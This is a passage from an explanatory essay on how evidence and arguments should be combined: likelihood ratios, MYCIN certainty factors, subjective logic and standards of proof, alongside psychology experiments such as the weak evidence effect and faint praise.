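Suppose a survivor who could see the ship would report a break 90 per cent of the time if it broke and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. A survivor who could not see it would guess, and report a break half the time in either case. The weight of her report then depends on how likely it is that she could see:

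| Chance that she could see | Weight of her report | Change on learning that she could not | Change on learning that she could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 decibans | −3.7 | +5.9 |
| 90% | 7.9 decibans | −7.9 | +1.7 |

The undercutting defeater can reduce weight to zero but no further. The supporting fact has no such fixed limit, because its effect depends on how much doubt there was to remove. People usually rely on a witness or on their own eyes because they assume that conditions are normal, as in the second row. Confirming that assumption adds little weight, while overturning it removes all of it. This is probably why work on defeasible reasoning focuses so much on undercutting defeaters and has no standard name for their counterpart.

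*Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence* (Oren, Norman and Preece, 2007) represents an opinion as three parts (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) that add up to 1. Negating a claim swaps belief and disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged, whereas distrusting a source turns both belief and disbelief into uncertainty.

Suppose a witness reports that the ship broke apart, with 0.9 belief and 0.1 disbelief, and a listener's trust in the witness is 0.7. The listener multiplies both figures by 0.7, which gives 0.63 belief and 0.07 disbelief, and the remaining 0.30 is uncertainty. With no trust at all, the listener is completely uncertain, but distrust never turns the report into evidence that the ship stayed whole.

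Keeping three numbers also makes it possible to distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence, which MYCIN could no longer do after it moved to a single running total. Suppose one of two independent witnesses has 0.8 belief in a claim, the other has 0.8 disbelief, and both have 0.2 uncertainty. The standard rule for combining such opinions gives 0.44 belief, 0.44 disbelief and 0.11 uncertainty, whereas someone who has heard no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. MYCIN's revised formula gives 0 in both situations, as adding weights of evidence would. A single total is still enough to determine which side is ahead.

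### More than two hypotheses

The likelihood ratio for a claim compares the claim with its negation. The negation is a single alternative when there are only two possibilities, but with three or more it is a mixture of alternatives whose weights change as evidence arrives.

Heckerman illustrates the problem with an attempt to identify an unknown aircraft from its speed, size and heat. The clues may be conditionally independent for each type of aircraft, but that does not make them independent for "not this type". Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be an airliner, a fighter or a cargo plane, and two clues have these probabilities:

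| Clue | Airliner | Fighter | Cargo plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Large body | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Both | 25% | 9% | 9% |

Each clue alone has a probability of 50 per cent if the aircraft is an airliner and, on average, 50 per cent if it is not, so its weight for "it is an airliner" is zero. But the two clues together have a positive weight. Their ratio is 25/9, or about 2.8, which raises the probability of an airliner from 33 to 58 per cent.

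The reason is that high speed makes a fighter the more likely alternative to an airliner. At first, a fighter and a cargo plane are equally likely. Once the speed is known, an aircraft that isn't an airliner has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, and fighters rarely have large bodies. If the body had been small instead, the same reasoning would have lowered the probability of an airliner to 23 per cent, with a fighter by far the most likely.

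With three hypotheses, a claim and its negation are still symmetric, because evidence with a ratio of 2.8 for "airliner" has a ratio of 1/2.8 for "not an airliner". But evidence against one hypothesis is no longer the same as evidence for a particular rival. For example, a clue that rules out cargo planes may support both of the other hypotheses.

The weights do add up if each comparison involves only two definite hypotheses. The high speed favours a fighter over an airliner by 9 to 5, and the large body favours an airliner over a fighter by 5 to 1. Multiplying these ratios gives the correct result, 25 to 9 in favour of the airliner. Someone with several hypotheses should therefore score them against each other and work out the probability of "not H" at the end.

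MYCIN faced this problem in its main task. Dozens of organisms can cause an infection, and Heckerman considers the independence that MYCIN's formula requires essentially impossible in such cases. The program could tolerate some error because it produced a group of leading diagnoses to treat. The team admits there would have been more reason for doubt if the program had needed to choose the single best diagnosis.

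A question that seems to have only two answers may have a third. "The *Titanic* did not break at the surface" is true if the ship reached the seabed whole or if it broke on the way down. Finding the wreck in pieces rules out only the first possibility. How strongly the wreck supports a break at the surface therefore depends on how probable a break on the way down was.

### Standards of proof

A court can treat the two sides differently even when their evidence has equal weight. In most civil cases a claim has to be more probable than not, but in a criminal case the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the claim in the standing example were an accusation, its probability of 62 per cent would be enough for a civil judgment but far too low for a conviction.

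The usual justification is that one mistake is worse than the other. A person who wants to minimise the expected harm should act on a claim only if

odds of the claim > harm of wrongly acting on it / harm of wrongly not acting on it

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the odds of guilt must exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent, to justify a conviction. This threshold favours the defence, but it does not give defence evidence more weight. Suppose the odds are 12 to 1 and a new defence witness halves them to 6 to 1, changing the verdict from guilty to not guilty. An equally good prosecution witness would double the odds back to 12 to 1 and restore the guilty verdict.

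Unlike a historian, a court also has to reach a verdict. A historian can accept a claim if its probability is above 91 per cent, reject it if the probability is below 9 per cent and leave it open in between, so the claim and its negation face the same standard. A criminal court must acquit in every case that remains open.

The burden of proof can work in a similar way for individual premises. In Oren and colleagues' model, each type of argument sets a condition on its premises. For one type, belief in each premise must be at least 0.5, so a premise that nobody has investigated does not qualify, and the person who uses it has to find support. For an argument from expert opinion, disbelief in the expert's qualifications must be below 0.5, so an expert whom nobody has investigated does qualify, and a challenger has to show that the qualifications are lacking. The two conditions treat the same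 ignorance differently because they represent decisions about who should have to investigate.

A presumption of innocence could mean either a high threshold for conviction or a low starting probability of guilt, and these are separate choices. The starting probability should reflect what someone knows before hearing the evidence, while the threshold should reflect the harm of a mistaken verdict. Lowering the starting probability to protect the accused would count the harm of a wrongful conviction twice, because the threshold already accounts for it.

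MYCIN's rules mixed evidence and harm in this way. Several organisms can infect burns, but one rule suggested treating burn patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. The team explains that the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight to make sure that doctors considered it. This may well have led to better treatment, but a doctor reading the certainty factor could not tell how much of it reflected the probability of infection and how much reflected the danger.

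The alternative is to estimate the probability from the evidence and lower the threshold for treatment. If failing to treat an infection is 20 times as harmful as treating an uninfected patient, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of infection is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The doctor can then raise the threshold for a patient who is allergic to the drug without pretending that the evidence of infection is weaker.

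## How people weigh sets of arguments

Doctors, jurors and historians weigh sets of arguments without consulting any of these rules. Psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly by measuring persuasion, so many of the results concern rhetorical strength.

Some results resemble averaging, a rule that the theories above do not propose. Under this rule, a side is as strong as the average of its arguments, so the case for the claim in the standing example has a strength of 0.3 and loses to 0.8, as it does under Pollock's rule. But a fifth supporting argument with a score of 0.1 would lower the average to 0.26, whereas it would raise a sum and leave the maximum unchanged.

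### Three arguments or nine

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students a message in favour of a new graduation exam. It contained three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. According to a Japanese summary, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, some students read that the exam would start the next year and others that it would start in ten years, so only the first group had much reason to care. Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), describes the results:

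- Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak.
- Students with more at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three.

The first group seems to have counted the arguments. If strong messages are usually longer, people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength, which could explain the counting (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985, *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*).

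The second group's responses fit adding, if the weak arguments had negative weights. They do not fit counting or a simple average, since nine equally good arguments have the same average as three. Negative weights are plausible because Petty and Cacioppo used "weak" in an unusual sense. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes their definition of a weak message as one that produces mostly unfavourable thoughts when people think about it. The weak arguments in the standing example, by contrast, all favour the claim.

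An average that includes the reader's initial opinion would produce the same pattern. Suppose a reader starts at 5 on a ten-point scale, and each strong argument is worth 8 and each weak one 3. Three strong arguments raise the average to 7.25, and nine raise it to 7.7. Three weak arguments lower it to 3.5, and nine lower it to 3.2. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish adding from this kind of averaging.

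Readers who are not involved in an issue are not always swayed by the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to the speaker's likability and not to the number of arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports another experiment, in which students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality and the number had no significant overall effect.

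These experiments all presented arguments for only one side. Catapano also describes a study in which people imagined themselves as jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defence. More arguments from either side moved their verdicts towards that side, as both counting and adding would predict.

### Weak arguments beside a strong one

In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch tested whether adding weak arguments to a strong one makes a case more or less persuasive. In four experiments, people read a case for a project and rated the project from 1 to 5. In the railway experiment, the strong argument was that a new line would save passengers 30 minutes, and the weak ones were that the ride would be quieter, less curvy and smoother. The last column of the table gives the average strength of the added arguments, rated from 1 to 5 by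 the participants or by a separate group beforehand.

| Project | People | Rating with the strong argument alone | Rating with the added arguments | Strength of the added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | 3.21 |
| Railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 2.82 |
| Swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | 2.27 |
| Health check, clearly weak additions | 123 in all | 3.56 | 3.11 | 1.58 |
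| Health check, moderate additions | (same experiment) | 3.56 | 4.07 | 3.35 |

Obermaier and Koch conclude that people add moderate arguments to a strong one but average clearly weak ones with it. The three weak arguments for the railway produced a rating of 2.70 on their own, and an equal average of all four arguments would be about 2.96, well below the actual 3.47. If people were averaging, they gave the strong argument nearly three-quarters of the weight.

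The figures also fit a single adding rule, so two separate rules aren't needed to explain them. In all five comparisons, added arguments helped if their average strength was above 3, the midpoint of the scale, and hurt if it was below. People may have treated an argument that fell short of some standard as a point against the project, but five comparisons are too few to establish this.

Quieter trains do not make faster travel less useful, so lowering the railway's rating looks like a mistake. The swimming pool case is less clear because the article put the cost of the renovation at 240,000 euros. Readers who learned that some of the work would be removing scratches from tiles could reasonably have thought the money would be better spent on a new heating system alone.

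### Speakers who argue too much

Even good arguments may add little when one speaker gives many of them. Catapano surveyed 249 people online, and 59 per cent thought that many arguments would be more persuasive than a few. She, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala then tested this belief.

In the first experiment, 369 people saw a social media post that gave three or nine reasons to try a brand of coffee. The longer list made people rate the coffee slightly higher but did not make them more interested in trying it. In the second, 374 people read one or ten favourable reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. The number of reviews made no difference to their attitudes or interest.

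Catapano explains this result as two effects that cancel, although it looks like taking the maximum. People who saw more arguments thought the speaker was more expert, which made the speaker more persuasive, but also more biased, which made the speaker less persuasive. In a third experiment, with 969 people and between one and ten reviews, both impressions were already stronger with two reviews than with one. Most people (84 per cent) expected a reviewer to post only one. The researchers varied the number of arguments but only measured the impressions, so the evidence for this explanation is partly correlational.

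Someone who added weights correctly might also have given the extra reviews very little weight, because ten reviews by one customer are not conditionally independent. If the reviewer has a hidden interest in the restaurant, all ten are suspect.

### Combining stated certainties

Persuasion experiments are a poor way to distinguish rules because it is hard to know how strong each argument seemed to each reader. Shultz, Zelazo and Engelberg (1989) avoided this problem in *Managing Uncertainty in Rule-based Reasoning* by stating the strengths. They told people, for example, that events A and B were independent sources of evidence for event C, that C was "moderately certain" to happen if A did, and that A was "highly certain" to happen. They also asked questions to find out what number each person attached to these phrases.

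They compared people's answers with the mean, the maximum, the minimum, MYCIN's revised formula and a simpler formula of Heckerman's, which combines two certainties x and y as

(x + y) / (1 + xy)

MYCIN's and Heckerman's formulas are both equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, but they convert the ratios to certainties differently. For certainties of 0.6 and 0.4, MYCIN's formula gives 0.76 and Heckerman's gives 0.81, compared with a maximum of 0.6 and a mean of 0.5.

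The answers correlated .858 with MYCIN's formula and .835 with the mean, which is not a significant difference. They correlated less with the minimum (.723) and the maximum (.694). The size of the answers fit MYCIN's formula better than the mean. People's average certainty was .378, close to the .362 and .380 that the two formulas predicted and twice the .189 that the mean predicted.

This is the clearest evidence that people can combine arguments and reach roughly the result they would get by adding the weights of evidence. But the task made this easy by stating that the two sources were independent and by using abstract events nobody had an opinion about. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

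An earlier experiment in the same paper is relevant to the weakest link principle. Each problem had a single rule with several uncertain conditions. People's certainty that all the conditions held was close to their certainty about the least certain one, and their certainty that at least one held was close to their certainty about the most certain one. Using the least or most certain condition in this way matched people's answers slightly better than the corresponding probability formulas did (a correlation of .728 against .706), and the formulas gave much more extreme answers than people did.

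Pollock's guess that people use something as simple as a minimum therefore has some support. But to reach the rule's conclusion, people seemed to multiply that result by the strength of the rule, whereas Pollock would have taken the minimum again.

### The weak evidence effect

In every formula that adds weights, another supporting argument raises a claim's score or leaves it unchanged. But in 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported five experiments in which a supporting argument lowered people's belief in a claim. One question, described by their university (Brown University, 2011), asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some people first read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read this, even though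 a separate group rated the tax credit as evidence in favour.

The effect also appeared when people could win money. In *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, Scharfenberg (2011) describes an experiment with 98 people a month before the 2010 congressional elections. Some read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race. Everyone could take $10 whatever happened, or $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Those who read about the endorsement were less likely to bet on a Republican win.

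Fernbach and his co-authors think that people focus on the cause they are asked about and forget other causes. Suppose the tax credit has a 5 per cent chance of bringing about the change, and all other causes together have an independent 30 per cent chance, so the chance that the change happens is 33.5 per cent. People who hear nothing about the credit may think of fuel prices and better batteries and answer 30 per cent, while those who hear about it may consider only the credit and answer 5 per cent, which is far too low.

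Readers of an online discussion, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, proposed the more charitable explanation that people usually give the best evidence they have, so weak evidence suggests that there is nothing stronger. One reader added that a credit of only $250 suggests that Congress has little enthusiasm for electric cars. The abstract of the original paper, which the discussion reproduces, reports that the second experiment ruled out the explanation that people give their best evidence. The effect also occurred when people predicted whether milk would spoil after a fridge had been without power for 30 minutes, and the explanation about Congress's enthusiasm doesn't apply to that case.

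### Faint praise

In other cases, the same fall in belief is reasonable. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 100, whether a university should accept an applicant called James to study mathematics. The students then read a reference and rated him again:

- When James's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell.
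- When a tutor who met James once a term wrote the same thing, there was no reliable change.
- When the teacher had already praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

The explanation is that a reference can provide evidence by leaving something out. Suppose the teacher would leave out James's mathematical ability 10 per cent of the time if he were good at mathematics and 60 per cent of the time if he were not. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 1/6. If the praise for his punctuality has a ratio of 1.5 in his favour, the reference has a combined ratio of 1/4 and lowers an even chance that he is good at mathematics to 20 per cent. A tutor who knows nothing about James's mathematics would leave it out either way, so the omission has a ratio of 1. The same praise still has a ratio of 1.5, and the tutor's reference raises an even chance to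 60 per cent.

In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), Harris and his co-authors treat faint praise as an argument from ignorance, meaning an inference from missing evidence. The inference is sound if the speaker is informed, honest and willing to support the claim. If the speaker prefers to report bad news, silence may even support the claim.

The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention or omit James's ability. Bayesian predictions from these estimates correlated .43 with the students' ratings, which moderately supports the theory. However, most students who read the tutor's reference also gave estimates implying that their ratings should fall somewhat, and the ratings did not reliably fall.

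The third result counts against averaging, under which a weak remark after strong praise should lower the rating. It also seems to conflict with the railway experiment. But the students revised a rating they had just given, while Obermaier and Koch compared separate groups. Someone who has just read a further compliment may be reluctant to lower their rating.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested the role of the speaker more directly with a game. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that they average less. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as the judge.

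A 6-inch stick is weak evidence for "above 5 inches". About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick, and among them such weak evidence lowered belief in the contestant's side to 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the rest, belief stayed at 50.1. Earlier theories, in which people compare each argument with a minimum acceptable strength, can explain the fall but not why it depended on what people expected of the contestant.

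The game has definite odds, so we can calculate how far belief should fall. Suppose every length from 1 to 9 inches is equally likely. If the contestant picked the 6-inch stick at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that the average is above 5 inches. If that stick is the longest of the five, the chance is only about 4 per cent. So the sceptical judges were right to lower their belief, and if they were sure of the contestant's strategy, they should have lowered it much further.

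Some of the other judges may have thought that a clever contestant would hold back the longest stick to look impartial, so they were not necessarily careless.

### A scoring formula and real changes of mind

Few studies compare a formal rule with people's responses to whole debates. *Have You Been Convinced?* tried this in 2026 with 500 discussions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. In half of them, the original poster had said they changed their mind. A language model split each discussion into short statements and labelled which ones supported or attacked others. A formula then scored the original opinion by adding support and subtracting attack.

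Given one discussion that changed the person's mind and one that did not, the best version of the method would rank them correctly about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Two language models that judged the discussions directly did no better than chance. The formula did badly when a discussion contained far more support than attack, or when long chains of arguments separated the attacks from the original opinion.

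This is very weak evidence that people add arguments, and weak evidence that they don't. The language model may have mislabelled the links, and a single comment may have changed the person's mind. The study varied the starting scores but always combined them the same way, so it did not compare adding with averaging or taking the maximum.

### From how people weigh to how they should

Some researchers think people mostly reason as they should, a view that *From Is to Ought* (2016) describes and contrasts with its rivals. If so, the experiments are evidence about the correct rule as well as about people's habits. But Petty and Cacioppo's two groups responded to extra weak arguments in opposite ways. At least one group was probably weighing the arguments badly, because the date of an exam can affect how much students care about it, but it is hard to see how the date could turn the same arguments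 from points in favour into points against.

It is also hard to define a "strong" argument. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's objection to defining strong arguments by the favourable thoughts they produce. If supposedly strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers could conclude that the arguments had not been strong, so the result would not count against their theory. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* finds that such experiments also mix up how well an argument supports an outcome with how desirable the outcome is. Obermaier and Koch chose their arguments mainly by how desirable the outcomes were, so their results are more relevant to choices like Luc's holiday than to factual questions like whether a ship broke in two.

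An experiment can reveal mistakes when the task has an independent answer, as the game with sticks does. It can also reveal evidence that a formula leaves out. In James's case, a rule based only on the words of the reference would leave out the most important fact about it.

The same may be true of some averaging. A participant in the online discussion *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* calls averaging a poor way to judge arguments but an easy way to judge the person who produced them. Suppose a listener cannot check a speaker's proof and gives it a 5 per cent chance of containing an error. By the earlier calculation for faulty proofs, the proof can favour its conclusion by at most 20 to 1. If the speaker then adds several foolish arguments for the same conclusion, the listener may reasonably raise the chance of an error to 20 per cent, which lowers the limit to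 5 to 1. The foolish arguments act as undercutting defeaters of the proof. A listener who can check the proof has no such reason to trust it less.
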